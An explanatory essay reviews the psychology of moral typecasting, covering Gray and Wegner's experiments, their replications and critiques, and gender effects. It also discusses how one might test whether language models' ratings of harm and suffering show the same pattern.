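# Moral typecasting in language models' ratings of harm and suffering

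## What moral typecasting is and what it predicts about ratings of harm

Moral typecasting is people's tendency to think someone is less able to suffer when they see that person as a doer of good or evil, and less responsible when they see that person as a sufferer. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner described the pattern in 2009 and tested it in a series of experiments. Language models can also rate how badly someone was hurt or how much sympathy a victim deserves, which raises the question of whether their ratings follow the same pattern.

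Suppose a heavy door swings shut on the hand of a woman who runs a famine-relief charity, and the same door shuts with the same force on the hand of an orphan. Running a charity does not make an injury less painful, but *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) gives reason to expect that many people will think the orphan hurts more, partly because of the charity leader's good works.

Moral typecasting uses two terms from moral philosophy. A moral agent is someone whom others see as able to do right or wrong and to earn praise or blame. A moral patient is someone whom others see as able to be helped or harmed, especially to feel pain or pleasure. ("Patient" here has its old sense of one who undergoes something.) Most adults are both. A puppy is only a patient, since people protect it from harm but do not accuse it of injustice. Moral typecasting is a psychological claim about which beings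 people think have these capacities, not a philosophical claim about which beings really have them.

### Two dimensions of mind

The theory builds on a survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). It showed online volunteers thirteen characters, among them a frog, a family dog, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, two ordinary adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each volunteer chose a survey about one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling hunger or exercising self-restraint, and compared the characters two at a time, marking on a five-point scale which of the pair had more of that capacity. The team analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

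The researchers averaged the answers for each character and calculated how strongly the capacities correlated across the thirteen characters. They then ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlations, and found two. Hunger, fear and pain loaded almost entirely on one, which they called Experience, with loadings (correlations with the dimension) of .97, .93 and .89. Self-control, morality and memory loaded on the other, which they called Agency, at .97, .93 and .91. Some capacities were split between the two, such as consciousness, which loaded .71 on Experience and .69 on Agency, and thought, which was almost as evenly divided.

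Respondents rated the baby high on Experience and low on Agency, and God low on Experience and high on Agency. They rated ordinary adults high on both and the dead woman low on both. They rated the fetus and the man in the vegetative state in the middle on Experience. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), this is a sign that people disagree about whether such beings feel anything.

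Respondents also answered two questions that connect this map to morality. When they chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, their answers correlated more strongly with Agency than with Experience. When they chose which character they would find it more painful to harm, their answers correlated more strongly with Experience. These correlations rest on only thirteen characters, and the volunteers came through links on psychology websites. They were 78% white and 70% Christian, which surely affected where God ended up on the map.

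If Agency and Experience are independent dimensions, it seems odd that one should fall when the other rises. Part of the answer lies in the method. The team used varimax rotation, which keeps the two axes at right angles whatever the data look like, so the finding shows that people can separate the two qualities and leaves open how they trade them off in a particular judgment. Gray and Wegner add that one can turn the same axes by 45 degrees without moving any character on the map. Write A for Agency and E for Experience. The turned axes are then

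M = (A + E)/√2, how much mind someone has overall, and

D = (A − E)/√2, how far that mind leans toward doing rather than feeling.

The thirteen characters differ greatly in M, from the dead woman up to the living adults, and that spread hides any trade-off between Agency (A) and Experience (E). A rater comparing two healthy adults has no reason to doubt that either has a full mind, so M stays about the same for both. Since E = √2·M − A, when M is fixed, any increase in A lowers E by the same amount.

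This shows only that typecasting is compatible with the 2007 map, since anyone can rotate any pair of axes by 45 degrees. The survey doesn't show that raters hold M fixed when they learn of someone's good deeds, and only experiments could settle whether they do.

### The doer and the sufferer

Gray and Wegner use the structure of a moral act to explain why people see more of one quality as meaning less of the other. Theft, for example, requires both a thief and someone who loses property. Two people can like each other, but stealing, hurting and rescuing are things one person does to another, so a person normally has only one of the two roles in a single act. Gray and Wegner propose that observers extend this division beyond the act. After seeing someone as a rescuer, observers expect that person to be a rescuer in unrelated situations and find it hard to picture them in need.

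In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) turned this into a general account, the theory of dyadic morality. They argue that people recognise wrongdoing with a mental template of two minds, one that intends and one that suffers. Schein and Gray (2018) give the fullest statement of the theory in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. In their opening example, people read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl and that she cried. They conclude that he did something immoral, even though "gished" is a made-up verb. Schein and Gray define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, and treat it as something people perceive intuitively and by degrees rather than an objective fact about the injury. They also argue that seeing an act as harmful leads people to see it as wrong, and vice versa.

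If that last claim is right, it is a problem for anyone who collects harm ratings, because ratings of how badly somebody was hurt also reflect what the rater thinks of the person who did it. For example, the same broken wrist could get different ratings because the attackers were different.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* argues that the template used by Gray and his co-workers describes moral situations by necessary and sufficient conditions, whereas decades of research show that the way people categorize things changes with context. Schein and Gray do call their template fuzzy, and they concede that the theory's earlier claims went beyond the evidence. Typecasting could hold even if much of this criticism is correct, since it requires only that people struggle to see one person in both roles, not that all of morality is about harm.

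*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) expresses typecasting as A ∝ 1/P, where A is how intentional a person seems and P is how vulnerable the same person seems. Varshney offers this as notation for Gray's theory and presents no new evidence for it. Taken literally, the formula is too strong, because if A times P were constant, nobody could be high on both or low on both. The 2007 respondents rated ordinary adults high on both and the dead woman low on both.

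### What a rater should do if typecasting is at work

A rater who typecasts should attribute less pain and less pleasure to a moral agent than to a comparable person with no particular moral record. The rater should also give a moral patient less blame for a misdeed and less credit for a good deed. Whether the agent is good or evil should not matter, so a charity leader and a serial killer should both seem less sensitive to pain than an insurance salesman.

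The charity leader is the most important case here because rival explanations predict different ratings for her. A rater that simply sympathises with people it likes would rate the killer's injury low, as typecasting also predicts, but the charity leader's high. Gray and Wegner note that a rater that believes in a just world, where people get what they deserve, should see the wicked person suffering more. Only typecasting predicts lower ratings for both. Low ratings for injured criminals are therefore not enough to show typecasting, since plain dislike would produce them too.

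Gray and Wegner also attribute the effect specifically to moral agency. On their hypothesis, general agency, meaning power, competence and influence without moral content, should not produce it. Directing a software company, for example, makes someone powerful without making them a hero or a villain, so the job alone should not change the director's perceived pain. This prediction is disputed even for human raters, and whether it is correct determines how to interpret any result about rich or high-ranking victims.

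The accident with the door is a poor test by these standards, because the orphan is presumably a child, and a rater may think, perhaps correctly, that a child's hand is easier to injure. A better test compares the charity leader with a furniture shop's bookkeeper of the same age and build.

### Getting a rating out of a language model

To get a rating from a language model, a researcher writes a prompt containing a short story or situation, a question and a numerical scale, and records the number the model returns. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models had to reply with only a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They put each version to each model 50 times, each time in a new chat, so that no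 earlier answer could influence a later one. Their question was about acceptability, but the same procedure can be used to ask about injury.

Researchers repeat the question because a chatbot normally draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a 4 and then a 6. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, collected up to three answers for each rating on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation between repeats was typically 0.38 to 1.25 points, depending on the model. A half-point difference between two victims in a single pair of answers could therefore be due to chance, but an average difference of that size across a thousand pairs may be meaningful.

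In Bolzoni and Capraro's experiment, two of the ten models answered 1 to everything and another answered 7 to everything. A gap of zero from such a model is weak evidence of even-handedness, because its answers are stuck at one end of the scale. Very grave acts cause the same problem. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), models rated killing near the top of the scale under nearly every role that the researchers named in the prompt, while ratings of more debatable acts had room to shift. Moderate injuries are therefore a better test for typecasting than murders. Refusals are another problem, because the missing answers may be unevenly spread. One model, Claude Fable 5, declined to answer 16 of 50 times when the question was about abusing a woman and never when it was about abusing a man.

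If the system gives access to its answer probabilities, one can also read them directly instead of repeating the chat. If p(k) is the probability of answering k, the average rating is the sum of k·p(k) over the scale. One can instead take the single most probable answer, but the results can differ widely. Suppose a model puts 55% on a 6 and 45% on a 4 for one victim, and the reverse for another. The averages are 5.1 and 4.9, a gap of 0.2, while the top answers are 6 and 4, a gap of 2. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) reports such a difference in a commercial model called Jev. Jev rated how acceptable it is to harass a man or a woman to avert an apocalypse, and the gap between the two was 1.69 points in the averages and 4.5 in the top answers. Some of Havinga's other models repeat an answer exactly, so fifty identical chats would add no information, and the test instead varies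 the wording and the direction of the scale.

Researchers test how a feature of the victim affects the rating by using a matched pair, two prompts that are identical except for that feature. Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite thousands of real personal conflicts so that only the genders changed. But changing one partner's gender can also turn a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, so the prompts then differ in two ways. Typecasting studies face a similar problem because describing a victim's moral record also suggests other traits. A sentence about famine relief hints at age, health, travel and income, so a careful matched pair needs a filler sentence that hints at much the same things without mentioning good deeds.

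The wording of the question matters as much as the story. A severity rating measures how badly a person was harmed, while an empathy rating measures how much sympathy or concern that person evokes. Sharma and colleagues asked separately about the harm or distress a person experienced and how much sympathy the person evokes. Typecasting in its strict form is about severity, since it concerns how much pain the rater believes is there. A low empathy rating could mean that the rater believes there is little pain, but it could equally mean that the rater accepts the pain in full and cares less about it. Severity ratings are not a pure measure of perceived pain either, because "badly" invites some judgment of how much the harm matters.

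### Why models might inherit the pattern

One hypothesis is that language models acquire typecasting from people, which could plausibly happen in two ways. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. If people write about heroes who shrug off wounds and victims who could not have helped what they did, a model that predicts such text well will have learned these associations. Developers later tune the model on human feedback, rewarding the answers that people prefer. People who typecast may prefer answers that do the same, and a model rewarded for expressing sympathy toward obvious victims may learn to express less of it toward others.

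There is some evidence that human moral patterns carry over to language models, but it is patchy. Models can match people on one question about a case and differ from them on another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared 19 model configurations with people on cases where drinking, smoking, drug use or bad diet had damaged a patient's health. The models' average rating of how responsible the patients were for that behaviour was 4.43 on a five-point scale, and the humans' was 4.42. But the models were much less willing than the humans to say the patients were at fault.

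It is also unclear whether the pattern comes from the training text or from fine-tuning. Bolzoni and Capraro cite an earlier proposal that fine-tuning methods such as human feedback, rather than the training text, caused a gender asymmetry in three of OpenAI's GPT models. That proposal was an interpretation of the results rather than a tested finding. A test would give a model the same matched pairs before and after its feedback training. If the model already gave injured benefactors lower pain ratings before that training, the pattern came from the text.

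## The experiments of Gray and Wegner and how well they hold up

The main evidence for moral typecasting is the 2009 paper in which Gray and Wegner introduced the idea. It reports seven studies, several of them in parts. The researchers gave short questionnaires to people in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations on and near an urban university campus. Some of the studies test typecasting much more directly than others, and the one that other laboratories have repeated is among the least direct.

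### Broken glass

In Study 1a, 69 people read about Sam, who pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and Roger, whose leg is cut by a flying shard. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Readers held Sam more responsible, and thought he acted more intentionally, when he was shown as an adult. They also thought Roger felt more pain when he was shown as a child.

Typecasting predicts this pattern, but the characters' ages could also produce it for other reasons. People may believe that cuts hurt small children more, which Gray and Wegner grant is common sense. Participants also didn't rate the same character on both responsibility and pain, since the responsibility question was about Sam and the pain question was about Roger.

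In Study 1b, sixty people each read about one man and rated both his agency and his capacity for pain and pleasure. The man was either Chris, an ordinary man in his twenties, or Matthew, an adult with a severe intellectual disability. In four short stories, he killed someone and stole a painting for a mafia boss, and defused a bomb and rescued hostages for a police sergeant. Readers rated Matthew as less responsible for both the good and the bad deeds. His average agency rating was 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.54 for Chris. They rated his capacity for pain and pleasure higher, at 5.83 compared with 4.28.

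The 4.28 is strangely low for a measure of how far people agreed that Chris, an ordinary man, can feel pain and pleasure. It is barely above the midpoint. Hardly anyone seriously doubts that he feels pain, so readers were presumably answering some other question, such as how easily he gets hurt.

Study 2 brought in people with outstanding moral records. Thirty-eight participants judged 14 individuals, each of whom steps barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet. There were three heroes (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.), three villains (Hitler, Osama bin Laden and the serial killer Ted Bundy) and three vulnerable people (an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down's syndrome). The other five were neutral, among them a network administrator and Britney Spears. Participants circled one of a row of faces to show how much pain each person felt. They also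 rated how much blame or praise the person deserved, from 1 for extreme blame to 7 for extreme praise. Gray and Wegner used the distance from the midpoint as their measure of moral agency:

moral agency = |rating − 4|

A perfect saint and a perfect villain therefore both score 3. The correlation between this score and perceived pain was −.67 across all 14 individuals, −.64 without the villains, and −.66 without the heroes.

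With only 14 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −.67 runs from about −.22 to −.89, so the relation could be weak or very strong. The paper also gives no correlation that excludes the three vulnerable people. Much of the pattern could therefore come from a belief that orphans and rape victims are fragile, rather than from a belief that saints are tough.

In a second version of the study, raters judged how long each person could keep a hand in ice water, and the correlation with moral agency was −.78. But a strong-willed person may hold on longer while hurting as much as anyone else. Self-control was one of the clearest marks of Agency in the 2007 survey of mind perception, so raters could expect a determined person to last longer without thinking that this person feels less.

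### Michael and Jeffrey

Study 3 was the first experiment, following correlational studies. Participants read about Michael and Jeffrey, two men alike in every respect but one, and most of the later studies used the same pair. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely Michael") to 7 ("definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 for "can't decide".

In Study 3b, a new chief executive plans to scrap a company's environmental policies. Jeffrey walks out of the meeting in protest and Michael follows him. Later, scalding coffee spills on both of them. The 50 readers thought Jeffrey deserved more praise (6.28) and Michael felt more pain (3.16). In Study 3c, the two men instead bring in polluting policies, and Jeffrey takes the lead and fires an employee who disagrees. The 42 readers again thought the coffee hurt Michael more, though their average of 3.64 was close to "can't decide". Study 3a tested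 the reverse effect, whether sensitivity to pain changes how responsible a person seems. Its 78 readers learned that Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain, and they held Jeffrey slightly more responsible for a car theft the two had committed together (4.41).

Liking cannot explain both coffee results, since Jeffrey leads a good protest in one story and a bad policy in the other. But he is the leader in both stories. He acts first, and in the second story he has the power to fire people. A reader who thinks leaders are tough would give the same answers without considering morality.

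Study 5 asked whether a role in one event carries over to an unrelated one. Jeffrey hides cocaine in Michael's desk and gets him fired. In a separate story both men trip and scrape their hands, and the 101 readers thought Michael felt more pain. The difference was about a quarter of a point. (The averages printed in the paper point the other way if the scale ran as it did in Study 3, so its ends were presumably swapped.)

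Study 6 kept the sufferer's record the same and changed who was with him. David, a high school science teacher, shares a train cabin with either a decorated Red Cross pilot or a frightened orphan when terrorists board and torture everyone. Readers thought David could withstand less torture beside the pilot than beside the orphan, rating his sensitivity at an average of 2.07 and 1.54 respectively on a four-point scale. Gray and Wegner explain this by the structure of a moral act, in which the presence of an agent implies a patient. Ordinary contrast also explains it, since most people seem sensitive next to a man who has flown through war zones. The result is a good reason for anyone writing matched pairs to keep the other characters in the story identical.

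### Moral agency against general agency

Study 4 addressed the problem of Jeffrey's leadership by trying to separate moral agency from general agency. This makes it the most important part of the paper for claims about powerful victims.

In Study 4a, 103 people read one of two stories. In one, Jeffrey talks Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying. In the other, he talks Michael into booking particular flights for a business trip. Both men then trip and scrape their hands on the pavement. Readers saw Jeffrey as acting more intentionally than Michael to a similar degree in both stories (5.51 for the restaurant and 5.30 for the flights). But they thought Jeffrey felt less pain than Michael only in the restaurant story, where the average pain rating was 3.47. In the flights story it was 4.09, which is indistinguishable from the midpoint.

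The table compares this with the other experiments in which Jeffrey was the agent. A positive number means readers thought Michael felt more pain.

| Study | What Jeffrey did | Distance from midpoint (points) | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3b | Led a walkout over the environment | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3c | Led a polluting policy | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 4a, moral | Led Michael out without paying | 0.53 | 0.35 |
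| 4a, non-moral | Chose the flights | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 5 | Planted cocaine on Michael | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Study 4a found the contrast that typecasting predicts, but the result is not very secure. The gap between the two stories was 0.62 points, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 1.17. The interval for the flights story alone is about 3.7 to 4.5, so choosing the flights could have lowered Jeffrey's perceived pain by more than a quarter of a point, about half the size of the moral effect, without the study detecting it.

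Choosing flights is also a very mild form of general agency. Jeffrey takes the initiative with one colleague, but he isn't rich or in command of anybody, and participants rated how intentionally he acted, not how powerful he was. Even a precise finding of no effect here would be weak evidence that there is none for generals or billionaires.

Another weakness is that the moral story involves only a bad deed. Readers may have disliked the man who proposed skipping the bill and therefore discounted his scraped hands. A third story, in which Jeffrey talks Michael into paying a stranger's bill, would have separated typecasting from dislike.

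Study 4b used a sharper contrast. Michael worked his way up from the mail room to become CEO of a large software company. Jeffrey works in a nursing home and is secretly a psychopath who enjoys hurting people and animals. A first group of 30 readers confirmed that the descriptions worked. They rated Michael as more powerful (1.77, where 1 is "definitely Michael"), more determined (1.70), more dominant (2.60) and more daring (3.23), and Jeffrey as more capable of evil (5.33). A second group of 35 read that both men are out walking one night while a murderer is on the loose, and guessed who was more likely to become the victim. On average, they picked Michael (2.77).

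This counts against the simplest rival theory, in which people see the strong as safe and the weak as victims and morality plays no part. On that theory readers should have picked the nursing-home worker. It does not show that power has no effect at all. Suppose a person's perceived patiency P falls by m for every unit of moral agency and by g for every unit of general agency. Let V be the psychopath's lead in moral agency and G the CEO's lead in general agency. Then

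P(CEO) − P(psychopath) = m·V − g·G

The result requires only that m·V be larger than g·G. It is consistent with g = 0, as Gray and Wegner propose, but also with a g large enough to make a CEO seem tougher than a bookkeeper. The study didn't include a bookkeeper, so its results can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

More seriously, Study 4b measured how likely each man seemed to become a victim, not his capacity for pain. Gray and Wegner defend the measure by saying that a moral patient is, at the most basic level, someone who can be on the receiving end of a moral act. But guesses about a murderer's next victim depend on many things that have no bearing on how much a stab wound would hurt him. A killer might choose the CEO for his money. A psychopath might be quicker to spot danger, or more vicious in a fight. Some readers may even have suspected that the secret psychopath was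 the murderer.

The two measures can diverge, since people can evidently see somebody as an easy target without seeing in them a richer capacity for feeling. In *Observing Social Exclusion Leads to Dehumanizing the Victim*, observers expected others to take advantage of a person who had been ostracized. Yet they also saw that person as less human, and part of what they denied was "human nature", a set of traits that includes emotional responsiveness and warmth.

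Study 4 therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that powerful people seem less able to suffer. Participants rated Jeffrey's pain in Study 4a, but he had almost no power, and nobody rated the pain of the powerful man in Study 4b. Gray and Wegner write that it would be surprising if moral agency and patiency were entirely separate from strength and weakness. If a language model rated an executive's injury as less severe than a clerk's, typecasting as they define it would not have predicted that. To call that result typecasting, someone would first have to show that the model treated the executive's job as a moral matter.

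### Pain pills for saints

Study 7 produced the paper's best-known result, and it does include good people. Participants imagined a drug called Salinex that has no lasting effects. Half imagined that it causes a few minutes of pain, and the other half that it causes a few minutes of pleasure. For each of 21 pairs of people, they then divided three tablets between the two members.

Participants gave the most pain to Ted Bundy, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then a high school teacher and a radiology technician, and finally an orphan and a victim of date rape. The order for pleasure was the reverse. Liking does not easily explain why participants gave more pain to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to the technician, and a wish to look decent would have discouraged it. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could cope with the pain, given his record.

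The design pushed people toward unequal answers, though. Three tablets don't divide evenly between two people, and the instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they designed the study to highlight sensitivity, and they leave it to later work to test how much people rely on it without prompting.

The choice of saints also matters because both are religious figures famous for giving up comforts. A participant might give Mother Teresa the extra tablet because they thought she would volunteer for it. The difference between saints and neutral people accounted for 57% of the relevant variance in the pleasure condition but only 15% in the pain condition, which is roughly what one would expect if people think of saints as ascetics who don't care much for pleasure. A charity leader who lived comfortably and enjoyed good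 restaurants would have been a better test.

### Small samples and side-by-side questions

The studies had between 30 and 103 participants each, counting the two parts of Study 4b separately. Borderline results are unreliable with samples of this size. If the true difference in Study 4a were exactly as large as the observed one, a replication with the same number of participants would reach statistical significance only about six times in ten. The pain results in Studies 3c and 5 were also close to the threshold for significance.

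Most of the pain ratings use only one question, and most conditions use only one story. The statistical tests are therefore evidence of how other readers might respond to the same story, but not of how people might respond to a different misdeed. All the sufferers are individuals, so the experiments don't show whether people typecast companies, armies or nations.

The format of the questions is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to compare people with language models. Most of the studies asked participants to compare two or more targets. If two men differ in only one stated respect and readers are asked which felt more pain, many will look for a way to base their answer on that difference. Gray and Wegner worry that participants could guess what the experimenters wanted. They also report that they chose comparisons partly because some effects were harder to detect without them in pretesting.

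The paper has no study in which separate groups of readers rated the pain of a good person, a bad person and a neutral one. Separate groups did rate the victims in Study 1, but those victims differed in age or disability, not in moral record. Researchers usually test language models in this missing format, with each version of a matched pair in its own chat. A model that showed no typecasting in that format might still be behaving as people would. A fair comparison needs human ratings collected in the same way.

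### What other laboratories repeated

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 psychological findings with a pool of 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. About half did not replicate, and the median effect fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to d = 0.15, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The typecasting effect, by contrast, rose from d = 0.80 in 2009 to d = 0.95. Among 8,002 participants, the adult who knocked over the glasses scored 5.41 for responsibility and the child 3.77.

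That headline figure comes from the responsibility half of Study 1a, which the team had chosen as its main outcome. The pain half, a secondary outcome, also replicated, though the effect was somewhat smaller than in 2009. The average pain rating was 5.44 for the child victim and 4.66 for the adult (d = 0.62), compared with 5.76 and 4.63 in 2009 (d = 0.85).

However, the findings that replicated are that people blame young children less than adults and think a cut hurts children more. One could predict both without the theory of typecasting. In the design that Klein and colleagues describe, a man harms a child in one condition and a child harms a man in the other, so the child victim always has an adult attacker. On Schein and Gray's theory of harm, people may rate the child's pain higher partly because they blame the adult attacker more, not just because of the victim's age.

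The online replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists Many Labs 2 as the only replication of Gray and Wegner and records it as successful. That label is correct for Study 1a but does not cover the stories about the saints, the psychopath or the two men with scraped hands, which Many Labs 2 did not use.

In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, a poster from the University of Hong Kong, Xiao criticised the original studies as underpowered and too dependent on single rating items. Xiao planned a broader replication with other measures, more combinations of good and evil, and groups as well as individuals. An abstract of the same project, *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, describes three studies in five parts and an extension. It leaves the sample size and results blank because data collection was to begin only once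 a journal had provisionally accepted the plan.

The replication appears never to have been published. Xiao's *Research* page lists several other replications, both finished and in progress, but not this one. Nor is it among the six publications on the Social and Economic Psychology Group's *Qinyu Xiao, B.A. M.Phil* page at the University of Vienna. Without it, the question about groups is no more settled than it was after the 2009 paper.

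### Do wrongdoers look like agents?

Typecasting implies that a wrongdoer seems more of an agent and less of a patient than an ordinary person. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) challenges the claim about agency and contrasts it with research on dehumanization, which finds that people deny cruel offenders human qualities such as rationality and self-control.

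In Khamitov and colleagues' first experiment, 60 American adults read about a 23-year-old called John. In one version he spends his nights mugging people, in another he spends them providing food and shelter, and in a third he works in retail. Readers rated seven of his mental capacities, such as the ability to make plans and work towards goals, using items from the 2007 survey. The benevolent John scored 5.95 out of 7, the retail worker 5.06 and the mugger 3.35. Under the interpretation of typecasting that the researchers tested, the mugger should have scored higher than the retail worker.

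Readers disliked the mugger, which might explain his low score. In a second experiment, a taxi driver who tortures stray animals scored lower than one who practises the guitar, even after a statistical adjustment for how much readers liked him. But ratings of harm and liking correlated at −.90, so the adjustment could do little to separate their effects. The team then wrote a story about a harmful man meant to be likeable and a benevolent man meant to be unlikeable. Readers still liked the harmful man less (2.58 against 3.76), so dislike remains a partial explanation. In another experiment, readers credited a fictional cigarette company with less agency when its cigarettes caused more lung cancer. This extends the research beyond individuals, but only for agency, not suffering.

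The dispute is partly about definitions. Khamitov and colleagues object that the 2009 studies measured intention, blame and praise, which require little agency in the richer sense that includes self-control and planning. People can blame a man for an impulsive attack because he failed to control himself. A defender of typecasting can reply that blame is the right thing to measure, since the theory defines a moral agent partly by it.

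That reply creates a problem for Gray and Wegner, because they also tied moral agency to the Agency dimension of the 2007 survey and used that link to explain why people might see less feeling in someone they see as an agent. If people credit wrongdoers with less planning and self-control, this explanation does not work for them.

Khamitov and colleagues' results affect how to interpret perceived pain, although they did not measure it. On the rotated axes of the 2007 map, more Agency means less Experience only if the overall amount of mind stays fixed. Dehumanization lowers the overall amount, so Agency and Experience can fall together. Khamitov and colleagues describe a study by Bastian, Denson and Haslam in which people ascribed less rationality and less emotional depth to offenders who had committed worse crimes. Dehumanization could therefore make an injured criminal seem to feel less,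 as typecasting does.

It gives no reason to expect the same of a good person, so the charity leader is again the more informative case. The 2016 experiments are only indirect evidence about her. Readers thought the benevolent John deserved moral protection about as much as the retail worker (6.12 against 5.89), with no sign of the discount in Study 7. But a person can deserve full protection and still seem tough, so the two results don't contradict each other.

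Later studies are divided. *Humanness Is Not Always Positive* concludes that research on perpetrators tends to favour dehumanization over typecasting. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) tested the two accounts with robots that harm people and also favoured dehumanization. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) reported that harm increased the mind people perceived in artificial entities, while benevolent intentions reduced dehumanization. The ostracism study fits neither account well, because observers saw the person who excluded someone as more human than an uninvolved person on three of four measures, and saw the victim as less human.

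## Which groups people think suffer less

The 2009 experiments described individuals and what they had done. People who study language models more often compare groups, such as men and women, executives and clerks, or the rich and the poor. Applying typecasting to those comparisons requires assuming that people see less suffering in any group they regard as strong, competent or in charge. The evidence for that assumption is fairly good for men and weaker than it looks for the powerful. The evidence on some disadvantaged groups goes against it, because people often think hardship has toughened these groups and so see less suffering in them.

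### Women as victims, men as perpetrators

In *Man up and take it*, Reynolds, Howard and colleagues (2020) applied typecasting to gender. They predicted that people would more readily see women as victims and men as perpetrators, and tested this in six studies with 3,137 participants in four countries.

In one study, people read about harm at work, such as a surgeon bullying a trainee, and then had to recall whether the harmed person was male or female, although the story never gave the person's sex. *It's easier to blame men than to see men as victims*, the researchers' own account from the Centre for Male Psychology, reports that participants overwhelmingly remembered a woman, especially if the story used the words "victim" and "perpetrator" rather than "party A" and "party B". In another study, people watched animated shapes and assumed that the ones that did harm were male and the ones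 that suffered it were female.

Those two results are about who comes to mind as a victim. Two other studies come closer to testing whether people think a man who is plainly the victim suffers less than a woman would. In one, an employee makes an off-colour joke to a colleague, and the researchers varied the sex of both. Participants expected a woman who heard the joke to feel more pain than a man would, and wanted to punish the joker more harshly if he was a man. In the other, managers dismiss a group of employees whose jobs are redundant. Participants thought the dismissed women suffered more than the dismissed men, and judged managers who fired women to be less moral.

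The joke is a doubtful test because the same words can be threatening to a woman when they wouldn't be to a man, so a higher pain rating for her might be accurate. The redundancies are a better test. It isn't obvious why losing a job should hurt women more, and the researchers say that men who lose their jobs fare worse, so a rater who knew this would have given the men the higher rating.

It is less clear that any of this is typecasting in Gray and Wegner's sense, because the dismissed men have done nothing good or evil. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (Graso and Reynolds, 2024) uses stereotypes to explain why such men might still be typecast. People associate men with power, status and assertiveness, these traits suggest agency, and agency makes it easier to cast somebody as a perpetrator. But power and status are general agency, which should not affect perceived pain on Gray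 and Wegner's hypothesis. *The Gender Vilification Gap*, a poster by some of the same researchers (Howard, Aquino and colleagues, 2017), cites earlier work in which people saw men as "bad but bold". Only badness is a moral trait, so a study that changes only the victim's gender changes moral and general agency together.

Another finding is the opposite of what typecasting, read strictly, predicts. Participants who assumed that the harmed person in the workplace stories was a woman also thought her more moral. On Gray and Wegner's theory, someone who seems unusually good should seem less able to suffer. A defender could reply that "moral" here meant innocent, as people would be expected to see a victim. That may well be right, but testing it requires a measure that separates doing good from merely doing no wrong, and the workplace result doesn't provide one.

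### Moral chivalry

Moral chivalry is a greater reluctance to harm women than men, or to accept harm to women. Someone can show it without believing that women suffer more, because they may think hurting a woman is more wrong. *Moral Chivalry* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2016) measured it with imagined and real choices. The imagined choices used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a bystander in front of a runaway trolley would save other people.

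| Task | Participants | Male target | Female target | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which bystander to push | 50, comparing the two | 88% | 12% | not applicable |
| Rate willingness to push (10-point scale) | 152, in three separate groups | 3.3 | 3.0 | about 0.1 |
| Money kept while someone receives shocks (out of £20) | 57, in two separate groups | £12.54 | £8.76 | 0.82 |

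The top two rows differ sharply. When people had to choose between a man and a woman, 44 of 50 chose the man. When separate groups rated one bystander each, the gap nearly vanished. FeldmanHall and colleagues report a significant effect of the bystander's gender in the second study, but most of it comes from a third group, which read about a "person" of unspecified gender and gave an average rating of 4.3. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the man and the woman runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.2 points. The result therefore doesn't show that participants were less willing to push the woman.

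Gray and Wegner's side-by-side questions may have enlarged their effects in the same way. Here, "women and children first" gives people a familiar rule for choosing. One participant explained that "women are fragile and it would be morally wrong", which mixes a belief about injury with a rule about conduct.

The shock experiment is much stronger evidence, because each participant saw only one target and had money to lose. Participants began with £20, which the researchers promised to multiply up to tenfold at the end. In each of 20 rounds, they could give up some or all of £1 to weaken or cancel a painful electric shock to another person. They then watched a video of that person's reaction. Those who watched the woman kept £3.78 less than those who watched the man, with a 95% confidence interval of about £1.30 to £6.30.

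Liking doesn't seem to explain the difference. An independent group rated the man in the videos as more attractive and approachable than the woman, and felt more positively about him. The woman didn't look as if she was in more pain either, since the researchers had chosen clips in which other raters saw similar expressions of pain. If participants also saw the two as hurting equally, they paid more to prevent the same pain in her. But the experiment seems to have used just one man and one woman, so something else about them could have caused the gap. A version with a dozen of each would be a stronger test.

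FeldmanHall and colleagues looked for the reasons in three further studies with 352 participants. Participants rated women's pain tolerance lower than men's, both when separate groups rated each sex (η² = .12, so the target's gender accounted for 12% of the variance) and when the same 50 people rated both (d = 0.98). Respondents also said that it is more unfair to harm a woman than a man (d = 0.34) and more morally unacceptable to harm her for money (d = 0.37). But people who read about the shocks reported being about equally upset by harm to a man, a woman and a person of unspecified gender.

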